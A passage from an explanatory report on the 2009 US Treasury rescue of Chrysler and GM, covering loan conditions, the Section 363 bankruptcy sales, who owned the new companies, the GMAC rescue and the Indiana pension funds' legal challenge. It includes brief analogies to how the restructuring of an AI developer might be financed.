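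The union let Chrysler hire more workers at a lower wage and froze pay for new hires until 2011. It also agreed to let an arbitrator settle any issues left open in the next round of contract talks, which in effect ruled out a strike. The VEBA accepted shares and a $4.6 billion note in place of a larger claim, which most accounts put at $8 billion to $10.6 billion.

According to the U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative Chrysler-Fiat Alliance* (2009), Chrysler's owners, Daimler and Cerberus, lost everything they had put in. They gave up their shares and the $2 billion they had lent. Cerberus also handed over the headquarters building, and Daimler paid $600 million into the pension funds.

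The Treasury rejected Fiat's original deal, which would have let Fiat take majority control of Chrysler before Chrysler had repaid the taxpayers. Under the new terms, Fiat still paid no cash and started with a 20 percent stake in return for its technology. It could earn another 5 percent for each of three achievements: building a 40-mile-per-gallon car in the United States, making a new engine there, and selling Chryslers through its network abroad. It could not take majority control until Chrysler had repaid its government loans, which gave Fiat a reason to want them repaid quickly.

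Nye points out that these agreements did not fully meet the six requirements, but the Treasury still declared Chrysler viable on 30 April. In June it committed $6.64 billion of new money to the restructured company, exceeding its own $6 billion limit, although Chrysler borrowed only about $5.1 billion of it. The requirements evidently worked as a bargaining position. Most of the deal was in place by the deadline, and the Treasury preferred an imperfect deal to liquidation.

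The government was more directly involved in planning GM's business. Within a week of Obama's announcement, Rattner and Harry Wilson went to Detroit with consultants and bankers to rewrite the plan with GM's managers. They worked through the brands, dealers, suppliers and subsidiaries. Nygaard notes that the administration did this without needing a decision from Congress.

Obama accepted the result on 31 May. GM would now close 11 plants and idle three more. The U.S. Treasury's *Obama Administration Auto Restructuring Initiative General Motors Restructuring* (2009) estimates that the old GM could break even only if Americans bought more than 16 million vehicles a year, and that the new GM would break even at 10 million. Sales in 2009 were about 10 million, so this plan, unlike GM's plan in February, did not rely on a recovery.

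### The controls that remained

The Treasury kept lending to Chrysler during and after its bankruptcy, and each loan had its own terms. The reporting duties were heaviest during the bankruptcy.

| | Bridge loan, January 2009 | DIP loan, May 2009 | Loan to the new company, June 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports | Weekly cash forecasts and a fuller report every two weeks | Weekly forecasts, comparisons with the budget and proof of compliance | Quarterly and yearly accounts |
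| Money | Government could block transactions over $100 million | No asset sales outside a few permitted cases, and limits on dividends | Minimum earnings, and limits on new debt, asset sales and dividends |
| Pay and perks | Limits on pay, approval of senior bonuses, no private aircraft | Limits on pay, expenses and aircraft | Limits on pay, expenses and aircraft |

The June loan also let the Treasury veto the renomination of certain directors and the choice of their successors. Chrysler could be freed from some of the financial limits, including those on selling assets, if two rating agencies judged its debt investment grade.

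Chrysler also had to keep up a certain volume of production in the United States for five years or until it had paid off the loan, whichever came later. It repaid the loan in 2011, so on these terms the requirement ran until June 2014, almost three years after the Treasury had sold its shares.

GM accepted similar commitments not to move jobs abroad. It also planned to build a new small car at an idled union plant, which would raise the American-made share of its US sales from about 66 percent to over 70 percent. The Treasury had the new GM publish the same quarterly reports as a listed company, although its shares were not yet on the stock market.

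### Did the government follow its own rules as an owner?

When the administration announced GM's bankruptcy, it set out four rules for managing its shares in private firms. First, it would sell them as soon as practicable. Second, if a firm asked for substantial help, the government could set conditions beforehand, including a restructuring and a stronger board. Third, once those conditions were in place, it would manage its investment in a "hands-off, commercial manner", stay out of daily operations and put no government employees on the boards. Fourth, it would vote its shares only on the choice of directors and on major corporate events.

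The second rule covers much of what the government had already done. Wagoner's removal, the plant closures and the domestic production requirements all came before the hands-off period began. Some of these conditions were not purely commercial. An investor interested only in profit would not have insisted that GM build its small car in an American plant if building it elsewhere was cheaper.

A decision about Opel, GM's European subsidiary, suggests that GM's new board had real independence from the government. Opel employed 55,000 people and needed money that the US government would not provide, so Germany lent it €1.5 billion to last until it found a private partner. When a deal was ready a few months later, GM's board turned it down and decided that GM would restructure Opel on its own. Nygaard attributes the decision to the directors, although the government had picked most of them.

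The administration did step in when GM considered moving its headquarters in 2009 from central Detroit to its technical centre in Warren, a suburb on the city's border, and blocked the move. A move within the same metropolitan area is hard to count as a major corporate event, and it would have made little difference to the region's jobs, but the city of Detroit would have lost its best-known employer. Politics explains the decision better than concern for the taxpayers' investment does.

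Dealership closures caused a bigger dispute, and this time Congress interfered. The Treasury had criticised GM's February plan for keeping too many dealers, and both firms used bankruptcy to drop dealers. Chrysler closed 789 of its 3,200 dealerships. GM offered the dealers it was dropping 18 months to wind down, and Goolsbee and Krueger report that more than 1,100 of GM's 6,100 dealerships eventually closed.

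Carmakers have dealers in nearly every congressional district, whereas a plant closure hurts one town. Dealers campaigned for new laws in Congress and in the states. Congress responded by creating an arbitration procedure in which dealers could seek to have their contracts continued or restored. Nye finds no sign that they won anything more.

GM had planned to cut its network from about 6,000 dealerships to 4,100 by 2012. If the plan and Goolsbee and Krueger's count cover the same dealers, GM closed just over half as many as planned. Arbitration may account for part of the gap, but neither source measures its effect. The four rules were a promise by the administration and could not bind Congress.

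The administration generally followed its rules more closely after the bankruptcies than before them. Apart from the headquarters, the clearest cases of interference came from its loan conditions or from Congress, not from how it voted its shares.

### Selling the stakes

The rule about selling early conflicted with the aim of recovering taxpayers' money. Ron Bloom, who ran the task force's daily work after Rattner, said the primary measure of success would be how much of that money came back. Selling early may mean accepting a lower price instead of waiting for the shares to rise.

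The government's exit from Chrysler was simpler because Fiat was a ready buyer. By April 2011 Fiat had met two of its goals, which raised its stake to 30 percent. On 24 May Chrysler finished repaying the loans it had received after the bankruptcy, which removed the bar on Fiat taking majority control. On 21 July 2011 Fiat bought the Treasury's remaining 6 percent for $500 million. It also bought Canada's shares, and in January 2014 it bought the VEBA's and became the sole owner.

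GM repaid its last government loan in April 2010. According to Canis and Webel (2014), in *The Role of TARP Assistance in the Restructuring of General Motors*, it used public money left over from the bankruptcy, which it had been holding in a restricted escrow account. The repayment therefore did not yet prove that GM could earn enough to pay its debts.

The government still had more than 900 million GM shares. It could not sell them gradually because they did not trade on any exchange, and the stake was probably too big for a single buyer. The Treasury waited until GM returned to the stock market in November 2010, then sold more than 412 million shares. Its stake fell from 61 percent to about a third, which ended its 16 months as majority owner.

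The Treasury then sold nothing for two years. In December 2012 GM bought back 200 million of the Treasury's shares at 7.9 percent above the market price, and the Treasury sold the rest on the open market over the following year. All of these sales were for less than the shares had cost the government. The last sale, on 9 December 2013, ended the limits on executive pay, the ban on corporate jets and the special reporting duties, almost five years after GM drew its first loan.

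## How did the government-financed bankruptcies work?

Chrysler filed for Chapter 11 on 30 April 2009 and sold its main business to a new company on 10 June. GM filed on 1 June and did the same on 10 July. Both used a Section 363 sale, which a judge can approve before creditors vote on a reorganisation plan. The US and Canadian governments lent the firms money to operate during bankruptcy and financed the new companies that bought the businesses.

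The administration wanted both cases to end quickly. Nygaard reports that keeping the two firms running cost taxpayers as much as $2 billion a month. To finish quickly, firms sometimes use a "prepackaged" bankruptcy, in which creditors agree on a plan before the firm files, but GM had too many creditors and shareholders for that. A Section 363 sale could go ahead even if some of them objected.

### Chrysler, 30 April to 10 June 2009

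Chrysler needed money as soon as it filed. On 5 May the Treasury and Export Development Canada, a Canadian government lender, agreed to a debtor-in-possession (DIP) loan of up to $4.1 billion. On 20 May they raised the limit to $4.96 billion. The Treasury provided about three quarters of this, and Canada contributed the rest to protect its share of North American car production. Chrysler's vice chairman, Thomas LaSorda, told the court that nobody else would lend to the company and that it would have to liquidate without the loan.

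Although a DIP lender is normally first in line for repayment, neither Chrysler nor the Treasury expected this loan to be repaid. According to *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module C*, Chrysler's financial adviser gave the court projections in which the Treasury recovered neither the DIP loan nor the $4 billion bridge loan from January. Members of the Treasury's auto team also told Congress's auditors in June that they did not expect the DIP loan to be repaid. Chrysler eventually drew about $1 billion from Canada and $1.89 billion from the Treasury, which got back about $160 million.

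The DIP loan was therefore close to a grant, but it gave the governments control over the timetable. By 4 May, Chrysler had to ask the judge for permission to sell its business, and the loan fell due 60 days after the filing. Fiat could also withdraw if the sale had not closed by 15 June. If the judge had given other buyers several months to come forward, Chrysler could have lost both its only lender and its only buyer.

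The buyer was New CarCo Acquisition LLC, which Fiat had formed for the purpose. It agreed to pay $2 billion in cash and take over some of Chrysler's debts in return for nearly all of the company's operating assets, including factories, brand names and contracts with the dealers and suppliers it wanted to keep. Judge Arthur Gonzalez let other buyers bid, but none did. He approved the sale on 31 May because he found that the only alternative was immediate liquidation (Gonzalez 2009, *In re Chrysler LLC*). Three Indiana pension funds that held some of the secured debt appealed, but the Supreme Court refused on 9 June to delay the sale further, and it closed the next day.

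Fiat put in no cash, so the Treasury lent the $2 billion to the new company, which paid it to the old company, which passed all of it on to the senior secured lenders. Chrysler owed these lenders $6.9 billion, so they recovered 29 cents on the dollar. By the time of the sale, lenders holding 92.5 percent of the debt had consented to it, up from 70 percent before the filing. Their consent allowed the judge to transfer the factories free of the lenders' claim on them.

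| Whom Chrysler owed | How much | What happened to the debt |
|---|---|---|
| Senior secured lenders | $6.9 billion | The old company paid them $2 billion |
| Daimler and Cerberus, on a lower-ranking secured loan | $2 billion | They recovered nothing |
| US Treasury, on the bridge loan | $4 billion | The new company took over $0.5 billion, and the rest stayed with the old company |
| VEBA, the retiree health trust | $8 billion to $10.6 billion | The new company gave it shares and a $4.6 billion note |
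| Suppliers and other trade creditors | $5.3 billion | The new company took over the debts to those it wanted to keep |
| US and Canadian governments, on the DIP loan | About $2.9 billion | It stayed with the old company, which had little left to pay it |

The new company took over about $29 billion of roughly $50 billion in liabilities, including pension obligations, and started with $33 billion in assets. The old company kept the remaining debts, the contracts of the 789 dealers that Chrysler was dropping, and some of the factories. Industrial Info Resources' *Chrysler Closing Five Plants as Part of Bankruptcy Proceedings* (2009) reported that Fiat's company was not buying five plants, which would have to close. The old company sold what it could and dissolved in April 2010.

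The table shows that some suppliers, who had no claim on any particular asset, did better than lenders who did. This is because, under bankruptcy law, a buyer can take over a supplier's contract only if the supplier receives what it is owed. Suppose Harlow, the invented carmaker, owes $2 million each to a seat maker and to a firm that makes parts for its old car plant. The new company wants to keep buying seats, so it takes over that contract and the seat maker receives its full $2 million. The new company has no use for the car parts, so it leaves that contract behind. The parts maker then has to claim its $2 million from the old company, which pays its unsecured creditors a third of what it owes them.

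Gonzalez treated this as ordinary practice and held that a buyer has the same freedom to choose when the government supplies the money. The Indiana funds argued that it reversed the legal order of payment.

### Who owned the new Chrysler?

Accounts of the rescue give the VEBA's share of the new Chrysler as either 68 or 55 percent because they refer to different dates. When the sale closed, the VEBA held 67.69 percent, Fiat 20 percent, the Treasury 9.85 percent and the Canadian governments 2.46 percent. Fiat could then earn another 5 percent for meeting each of three goals, and each time it did, the other owners' shares shrank in proportion. After Fiat met all three, the VEBA held 55 percent.

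| Owner | At the sale (%) | After one goal (%) | After two goals (%) | After all three (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VEBA | 67.69 | 63.46 | 59.23 | 55.00 |
| Fiat | 20.00 | 25.00 | 30.00 | 35.00 |
| US Treasury | 9.85 | 9.23 | 8.62 | 8.00 |
| Canadian governments | 2.46 | 2.31 | 2.15 | 2.00 |

The middle columns can be calculated from the first. Once Chrysler meets all three goals, the other owners together hold 65 percent instead of 80, so the VEBA's share is 67.69 × 65/80, or 55 percent. The court's description of the deal lists 55 percent for the VEBA, 8 for the Treasury, 2 for Canada and 20 for Fiat. The remaining 15 percent is the stake Fiat had yet to earn. Fiat also had the right to acquire 5 percent for each goal Chrysler had not met by January 2013, so everyone could expect the VEBA's share to fall to 55 percent.

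The VEBA also had less to gain from its shares than a majority owner normally would. Under a separate agreement, it could keep no more than $4.25 billion from selling them, a limit that grew by 9 percent a year from January 2010. The Treasury would receive anything above the limit and give Canada a fifth of it. If the VEBA had sold its whole stake for $6 billion in January 2012, the limit would have been about $5.05 billion, and the governments would have received the other $950 million. The VEBA could recover much of what Chrysler had owed it, but most of the profit from a very strong recovery would have gone to taxpayers.

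### GM, 1 June to 10 July 2009

GM's bankruptcy followed the same pattern on a much larger scale. At the end of March 2009, GM reported assets with a book value of $82 billion and about $172 billion of liabilities. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated that a liquidation would bring in only $6 billion to $10 billion after costs. Judge Robert Gerber of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Southern District of New York accepted that estimate in *In re General Motors Corp*.

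GM had no partner like Fiat, so the Treasury set up the buyer itself. The buyer soon took the General Motors name, and the old company became Motors Liquidation Company. The Treasury agreed to a DIP loan of $30.1 billion, and Canada lent about $3 billion more. Nygaard reports that the Treasury paid out $23 billion two days after the filing and the remaining $7.1 billion on the day of the sale. The Treasury's loan to GM was more than ten times what Chrysler drew, partly because it also had to fund the new company through its restructuring, which the Treasury covered with a separate loan at Chrysler.

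The Treasury again set a deadline, saying it would stop lending unless Judge Gerber approved the sale by 10 July. GM's chief executive, Fritz Henderson, testified that the company would have to liquidate if the lending stopped. Gerber called the idea of finishing an ordinary reorganisation in 90 days "ludicrous" and approved the sale on 5 July. The new GM opened for business on 10 July, but the old company's case was still in court in 2021.

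The new GM bought all of the old company's assets except those on a list of exclusions, which included $1.175 billion in cash for winding up the old company, some real estate and parts of the Saturn business. Debts stayed with the old company unless the sale agreement transferred them.

- The new GM took over the written warranties on cars that old GM had sold, the duty to carry out recalls, and the benefits of workers covered by the UAW contract.
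- It also took over substantially all the contracts with direct suppliers, along with those of the dealers GM was keeping.
- The old company kept about $27 billion of unsecured bonds, claims from people who had fallen ill from asbestos, and claims for injuries in accidents before the sale.

### How the Treasury's loans became 60.8 percent of GM

The Treasury bought GM mostly by giving up debt. In *In re Chrysler LLC* (2009), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit explained that a secured creditor can often make a "credit bid", offering to cancel what the company owes it instead of paying cash. Suppose Harlow's bank, which has a $40 million loan secured on the truck plant, bids that loan for the plant. If it wins, it owns the plant and Harlow no longer owes it the $40 million. Any other bidder has to offer more than $40 million in cash.

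The Treasury bid for GM mainly by giving up loans it had made to the company. It had lent GM $19.4 billion before the bankruptcy, and the loan that funded GM during the bankruptcy brought the total to $49.5 billion. The new GM took on $6.7 billion of this as debt, and about $1.2 billion went towards winding up the old company. The Treasury exchanged the rest, a little over $40 billion, for 60.8 percent of the new GM's ordinary shares and $2.1 billion of preferred stock, which pays its dividends before ordinary shares do. No one else bid, which did not surprise the bankruptcy judge, Robert Gerber, since the US and Canadian governments were investing mainly to protect jobs, suppliers and communities and not because GM was a good purchase.

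The task force could have left all $49.5 billion as loans, but according to Nygaard, its members calculated how much money the new GM would need and concluded that so much debt would weigh it down as the old debts had. Some of them disliked the government owning such a large company, but shares required no fixed payments. The drawback for taxpayers was that the value of their investment now depended on GM's share price.

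| Owner | Ordinary shares (%) | Preferred stock | Warrants | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Treasury | 60.8 | $2.1 billion | None | Somewhat over $40 billion of loans |
| VEBA | 17.5 | $6.5 billion | For 2.5% of the shares | Its claim to about $20 billion |
| Canada and Ontario | 11.7 | $0.4 billion | None | Most of the roughly $9.5 billion they put in |
| Old GM, for bondholders and other unsecured creditors | 10.0 | None | Two, each for 7.5% of the shares | The assets it sold |

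A warrant is a right to buy shares later at a fixed price. Old GM had two, one priced as if all of the new GM's shares were worth $15 billion and the other as if they were worth $30 billion. If the shares later became worth $60 billion, the holder of the first warrant could pay about $1.1 billion for 7.5 percent of them, a stake worth about $4.5 billion (ignoring the effect of creating the extra shares). The warrants therefore gave the bondholders a larger part of any recovery without costing the new GM anything at the start. Old GM would also get another 2 percent of the shares if its unsecured creditors' claims exceeded $35 billion.

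Holders of most of the bonds supported the deal. A minority objected, partly because the VEBA, also an unsecured creditor, received more for a smaller claim.

The new GM kept Chevrolet, Cadillac, Buick and GMC, its most profitable brands. GM began winding down Saturn and Pontiac in 2009. In 2010 it sold Saab, and it closed Hummer after failing to find a buyer. It planned to cut its US plants from 47 to 33 by 2012. As part of the sale, the new GM offered jobs to all of the old company's non-union staff and UAW members, but GM's workforce still shrank by more than 20 percent between 2008 and 2009.

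### Did the factories keep running?

Chrysler stopped all of its manufacturing on 4 May, four days after it filed for bankruptcy, according to Associated Press' *Chrysler plans to restart 7 assembly plants* (2009). Obama had raised the possibility of bankruptcy in March, but he had described a process that would clear away old debts "even as workers stay on the job building cars". Only one assembly plant, which made the Dodge Viper sports car in Detroit, restarted in mid-June, after the sale had closed. Associated Press' *Chrysler to restart 7 assembly plants* (2009) reports that seven more in the United States, Canada and Mexico restarted on 29 June, together with the factories that supplied their engines, transmissions and body parts. The eight assembly plants employed about 15,000 people.

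Chrysler's main factories stood idle for eight weeks, including almost three weeks after the new company had taken over. Gonzalez wrote that Chrysler had been "forced to cease operations in order to conserve resources" and kept the factories ready to restart quickly. Hourly workers received unemployment benefits and a company supplement, which CBS News reported would together replace most of their basic pay.

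Dealers stayed open while the plants were closed, and Knowledge at Wharton's *Chrysler Retools with New Owners and Soon, a More Fuel-efficient Lineup* explained at the time that they would keep selling cars. Most buyers would have noticed little, since they choose from the cars already on a dealer's lot. AI developers sell a continuous service and would have no such stock to sell during an eight-week stop, so their customers would notice at once.

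The evidence for GM is less complete. MPR News' *GM to shut many U.S. plants up to 9 weeks* (2009) reported on 22 April that GM planned to close most of its US factories for up to nine weeks in the summer, around its normal two-week break in July. The next day GM said it would cut about 190,000 vehicles from its second- and third-quarter production schedules. Many of the laid-off workers would get about 70 percent of their pay, according to PBS (2009).

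GM announced these cuts more than five weeks before it filed for bankruptcy, so they show its planned production for June and July, not its actual production. GM was also stopping the lines because it and its dealers had too many unsold cars, although some analysts thought that talk of bankruptcy was already driving buyers away. PBS notes that GM had already closed 20 North American factories for part of the winter and that Chrysler had closed all 30 of its plants for a month.

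A managed bankruptcy did not require the factories to keep running. Chrysler could stop production because the government was paying its bills and the company was going to restart. Gonzalez expected a long shutdown to do lasting damage, because skilled workers would find other jobs, dealers and suppliers would go out of business, and consumers would lose confidence.

### Keeping car buyers, suppliers and dealers

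In March 2009, the government promised to back the warranties on new cars that GM and Chrysler sold during their restructuring, so that buyers could count on repairs. The money for repairs sat in separate companies set up for the purpose, so it would still be there if a carmaker collapsed. The guarantee could last until 30 June 2010 for Chrysler and 31 July 2010 for GM, but either firm could leave the scheme once it had finished restructuring. A firm that left would use the money remaining in these companies to pay down its debt to the Treasury and keep anything left over.

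GM's sales in June suggest that buyers cared about both the warranty guarantee and the length of the case. Gerber heard that GM sold fewer vehicles than it had expected to fleet customers, because they did not know what the bankruptcy would mean for them. It sold more than expected to ordinary buyers, partly because they thought the case would end quickly. Even so, GM described its sales as "terrible". One month of sales cannot separate the effect of the guarantee from that of the case's speed, but it shows no sign of the mass loss of customers that GM had predicted when it argued against filing.

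Suppliers were in a more dangerous position. GM used about 11,500 of them in North America, and Gerber noted that more than 600 relied on GM for over 30 percent of their revenue. With that much dependence, one carmaker's failure could cause many others. A supplier that feared bankruptcy might also demand cash before delivery, which a carmaker short of cash could not have paid.

The government's $5 billion supplier programme let suppliers sell the Treasury the bills that GM and Chrysler owed them for parts already shipped, or have the Treasury guarantee those bills. GM and Chrysler used only $413 million of this, probably in large part because the new companies that bought their assets in bankruptcy took over the contracts of the suppliers they needed, so those suppliers could expect their customers to pay them. Chrysler's suppliers still had to get through eight weeks in which its assembly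 lines needed almost no parts.

### The rescue of GMAC

A carmaker also needs a lender for its dealers. Suppose a Harlow dealer wants 50 trucks at $30,000 each. It borrows the $1.5 million from a finance company, Harlow gets its money when the trucks leave the factory, and the dealer repays the loan as it sells the trucks. If the finance company stops lending, the dealer cannot stock the trucks and Harlow cannot sell them, even if customers are waiting.

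GM's finance company was GMAC, a former subsidiary in which GM still owned a large stake. Matsumoto and Nygaard report in *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module D* that in 2008 GMAC financed 81 percent of GM's sales to dealers and 32 percent of its sales to the public. The Treasury concluded that GM could not survive without GMAC.

GMAC was in trouble mainly because of its mortgage subsidiary, which lost $10 billion in 2007 and 2008, while its car-lending business lost about $0.6 billion. The losses damaged GMAC's credit rating, so it had to pay more to borrow the money it lent to dealers and car buyers.

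Three public bodies rescued GMAC. On 24 December 2008 the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, let it become a bank holding company, which brought closer supervision and access to more of the emergency lending meant for banks. One Federal Reserve governor, Elizabeth Duke, voted against this. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures bank deposits, guaranteed some of GMAC's new debt, and the Treasury bought shares in the company.

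| Source of support | What it did | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve | Made short-term loans to GMAC's bank | $5.0 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Financed purchases of GMAC's short-term debt | $7.6 billion |
| Federal Reserve | Offered loans to investors who bought securities backed by GMAC's car loans | $2.7 billion |
| FDIC | Guaranteed new debt | $7.4 billion |
| US Treasury | Bought shares between December 2008 and December 2009 | $17.2 billion |

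Adding up the rows would overstate the help GMAC received, because it used some of the Federal Reserve's money for only a few months and investors borrowed only $533 million to buy the $2.7 billion of securities. The Treasury's $17.2 billion was capital that could absorb losses, and it exceeded the roughly $10.5 billion the Treasury committed to Chrysler.

Part of GMAC's new capital was for lending to Chrysler's dealers and customers. A reliable source of such credit was one of the Treasury's six conditions for saving Chrysler, and Chrysler's finance company, Chrysler Financial, could not support Chrysler's recovery. On the day Chrysler filed for bankruptcy, GMAC agreed to take over the lending, provided that the Treasury put more money into GMAC and regulators approved. The Treasury also set aside up to $350 million of its loan to the new Chrysler to help pay for the switch.

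## Was it lawful and fair to creditors?

The three Indiana funds that appealed against the Chrysler sale thought it unfair that secured lenders recovered 29 cents on the dollar while the VEBA received most of the new company. The bankruptcy court and the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit both approved the sale, but neither decided whether the government could lawfully spend bailout money on a carmaker. The Supreme Court later vacated the Second Circuit's ruling.

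The Indiana funds invested for the state's police, teachers and construction projects. They held about $42 million of the $6.9 billion in senior debt, or less than 1 percent, according to the government's brief to the Supreme Court, *Indiana State Police Pension Trust v. Chrysler, LLC* (Department of Justice, 2009). At 29 cents on the dollar, they got back about $12 million and lost about $30 million. In the funds' petition, the Indiana Attorney General (2009) complained that the Treasury had made further loans conditional on a restructuring that gave billions to unsecured suppliers and workers but paid the secured lenders only in part.

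The courts moved quickly on the Chrysler sale. Judge Gonzalez heard evidence for three days before approving it at the end of May 2009. The Second Circuit heard the appeal on 5 June and upheld the sale the same day, but did not publish its reasons until August, eight weeks after the sale had closed.

### Was the sale a reorganisation plan in disguise?

The funds argued that Chrysler was using a Section 363 sale to avoid the creditors' vote that a Chapter 11 plan requires. The new company would have the same name, make the same vehicles, and keep most of the same employees and managers. Lawyers call such a sale a "sub rosa" (secret) plan.

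Both courts applied a test from a 1983 case about Lionel, the toy-train maker. Under that test, a firm needs a good business reason to sell major assets before creditors vote on a plan. The judge should consider how much of the firm is for sale, how the price compares with any appraisals, whether a plan is likely soon and, most importantly, whether the asset is losing value. The Second Circuit refused to let Lionel sell its stake in an electronics company because the stake was holding its value and Lionel's chief executive admitted that he was selling only because creditors insisted.

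The rule began with perishable goods. In 1913, for example, the Second Circuit upheld a quick sale of a bankrupt merchant's handkerchiefs because they would be worth much less after Christmas. The same court called Chrysler a "melting ice cube". Its factories were idle, and Gonzalez found that the business was losing nearly $100 million in value each day.

The lenders' alternative to the sale was a liquidation, which Chrysler's valuation expert estimated on 20 May would yield between nothing and $800 million. In early May he had put the upper limit at $1.2 billion, but Chrysler had since spent $400 million of its cash. The last two columns below assume that the senior lenders would have received all the proceeds and shared them in proportion to what each was owed.

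| Outcome | Total | Per dollar of senior debt | Indiana funds' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale to the new company | $2 billion | 29 cents | $12.2 million |
| Liquidation, highest estimate in early May | $1.2 billion | 17 cents | $7.3 million |
| Liquidation, highest estimate on 20 May | $0.8 billion | 12 cents | $4.9 million |
| Liquidation, lowest estimate | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

The funds asked Gonzalez to disregard the expert's testimony because his firm would earn a fee if the sale went through. Gonzalez refused, because such fees are common and the funds had not objected when Chrysler hired the firm. The funds did not refute the expert's estimate. On appeal they said that the lenders' collateral was worth about $25 billion. That might have been true if healthy carmakers had been competing to buy it, but Chrysler had discussed alliances with 15 companies, including GM, Toyota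 and Volkswagen, and only Fiat had made an offer.

The Second Circuit accepted much of the funds' description. The sale left the senior lenders $4.9 billion short and would probably leave nothing for anyone else, so it had an "enormous influence" on any later plan. The judges still held that the sale was legal. In 1983 another court had rejected a deal by the airline Braniff because the contract dictated terms of Braniff's future reorganisation plan. The judges found that Chrysler's contract did not do this, so the sale needed only a good business reason.

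This answer is strong because the factories were idle and there was no other buyer. Its weakness is that the government helped create the urgency by setting a deadline on its own loan. The Second Circuit called Fiat's mid-June deadline "tight and seemingly arbitrary" but saw little chance that anyone could have forced an extension.

### Did the union trust get the lenders' money?

The funds objected that the VEBA, an unsecured creditor, received shares and a note while the secured lenders were still owed $4.9 billion. Gonzalez answered that "not one penny" of the value of Chrysler's assets had gone to anyone but the senior lenders. The VEBA's shares were in the new company, and he attributed their value to government loans, Fiat's technology and new managers, none of which had belonged to the old company.

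Whether this is convincing depends on what the old company's assets were worth. Suppose Harlow Motors, the invented carmaker, has a $40 million bank loan secured on a truck plant that only the government will buy. The plant's machines and land would sell for $30 million, so the government's new company pays the bank that amount. The government then pays to restart production, and the new company gives the retirees shares worth $15 million. On Gonzalez's reasoning, the bank has received everything the plant was worth and the retirees' shares are a gift from the government. But if a private buyer would have paid $40 million for the working plant, the bank has lost $10 million, and most of the retirees' gain has come at its expense.

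Gonzalez could point out that nobody else had bid for Chrysler. Douglas Baird, a bankruptcy scholar at the University of Chicago, thought the bidding rules made this weaker evidence than it looked. Baird (2009) told a House subcommittee in *Ramifications of Auto Industry Bankruptcies, Part III* that a rival bidder had to take on the same obligations as the government's buyer. If a company is worth $10, a buyer free of its debts will bid $10. If the buyer has to pay $6 to one group of creditors, it will bid only $4, leaving that for the other creditors to share. The auction rules then decide who gets paid, without the protection of a creditor vote. Chrysler could accept a bid on other terms after consulting the union, but it had no duty or incentive to do so.

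Baird accepted that the judges had tolerated these rules because they expected no rival bidder anyway, but he faulted them for not checking, which would have cost little. An earlier search had produced only one offer, with no cash from the buyer, so it is unlikely that anyone would have paid more than $2 billion for all of Chrysler. That search is weaker evidence of what a buyer might have paid for Jeep alone, free of the union's claims.

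The Second Circuit did not need to settle this, because it found that the lenders had consented to the sale. When they made the loan, they all agreed that a trustee would hold the collateral. If Chrysler went bankrupt, lenders holding a majority of the debt could have their agent tell the trustee to release it, and the minority would be bound. Lenders holding 92.5 percent of the debt had agreed to the sale. The funds cited a clause that required every lender's written consent, but that clause applied to changes in the loan documents, and the sale had not changed them. The court therefore said that questions about the debt's priority were "simply not presented".

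Finally, the funds argued that the government had bullied the majority of lenders into accepting the sale. Many of the biggest lenders were banks that had received TARP money, so they had a reason to stay on good terms with the Treasury. The court found no evidence of coercion in the record. A lender choosing between 29 cents and at most 12 cents on the dollar would have accepted the sale without any pressure, so the vote doesn't show whether the government bullied anyone.

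People injured by Chrysler's cars and people with asbestos claims also appealed, because the sale barred them from suing the new company. They could still sue the old one, but it had little or no money to pay damages. The Second Circuit rejected their appeals because they would have done no better in a liquidation, where billions of dollars of secured debt would have been paid first. The court declined to decide whether the sale also barred claims by people injured after it in cars the old company had made. Baird thought the law should put injured people ahead of secured lenders in every bankruptcy, though he acknowledged that this view was controversial.

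### Could the Treasury use TARP money for carmakers?

The TARP law covered "any financial institution". It listed banks, savings associations, credit unions, securities brokers and insurers as examples, but did not limit the term to them. The Indiana funds argued that a carmaker was plainly not a financial institution, and that nothing in the law let the Treasury arrange and finance the reorganisation of a private company.

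The government's lawyers replied that any industry whose troubles could damage the banking system counted as a financial institution. They also argued that Chrysler Financial, the company's lending arm, would fail if Chrysler did. This second argument is hard to reconcile with the rescue, because the government was paying GMAC to take over lending to Chrysler's dealers and customers.

The Second Circuit called the government's reading "surely an expansive definition" and described the scope of TARP as a "vexed issue". It did not resolve the issue because it held that the funds lacked standing to bring the case, which requires, among other things, a real injury. Gonzalez had found that the collateral would have fetched no more than $2 billion in a liquidation, and the lenders had received $2 billion. The judges concluded that the funds were not injured by receiving fair value, even if it was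 less than they had hoped for.

This left few people who could have challenged the spending. Taxpayers generally cannot sue over how the government spends public money, and the lenders closest to the deal had just lost because they could not show an injury. The TARP law instead relied heavily on oversight by Congress, through regular reports, an oversight panel and a special inspector general. These bodies could criticise the Treasury but could not cancel the sale. A government that wanted to pay for restructuring an AI developer could not cite Chrysler as a ruling that money set aside for one industry may go to another.

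### What did the Supreme Court decide?

The funds asked the Supreme Court in September 2009 to review the case, but the sale had closed in June. Under bankruptcy law, an appeal can't undo a sale to a buyer who acted in good faith unless a court paused the sale before it closed. Congress wanted buyers to know that their purchases were final, since they would otherwise pay less.

The funds said they did not want to undo the sale, only to change who got the proceeds. The Department of Justice answered that the funds themselves had complained that the sale dictated what each creditor would get, so changing the payments would mean changing the sale. It asked the Court not to take the case, which would have left the Second Circuit's ruling in force.

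On 14 December 2009 the Court instead vacated the Second Circuit's judgment and sent the case back with instructions to dismiss the appeal as moot, meaning that courts could no longer do anything about the dispute. The Second Circuit did so in January 2010. The new Chrysler kept its factories and the funds got no more money, but judges in later cases did not have to follow the Second Circuit's ruling, though they could still find its reasoning persuasive. Gonzalez's approval of the sale survived as the decision of a single bankruptcy judge. The older Lionel test remained binding in the Second Circuit, which covers New York, where many large firms file for bankruptcy.

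### The argument among bankruptcy scholars

In *Assessing the Chrysler Bankruptcy* (2010), law professors Mark Roe and David Skeel make one of the best-known cases against the Chrysler sale. They call it a "pseudo-sale" to a new entity that the government had funded, and conclude that it did not comply with good bankruptcy practice. They compare it to the equity receiverships of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. In many of those cases, a failing railroad's managers and favoured creditors had a court sell it to a new company that they controlled. The price could be low because nobody else was able to bid, and small creditors often had to take what the insiders offered. Congress later wrote rules on disclosure and voting to protect small creditors.

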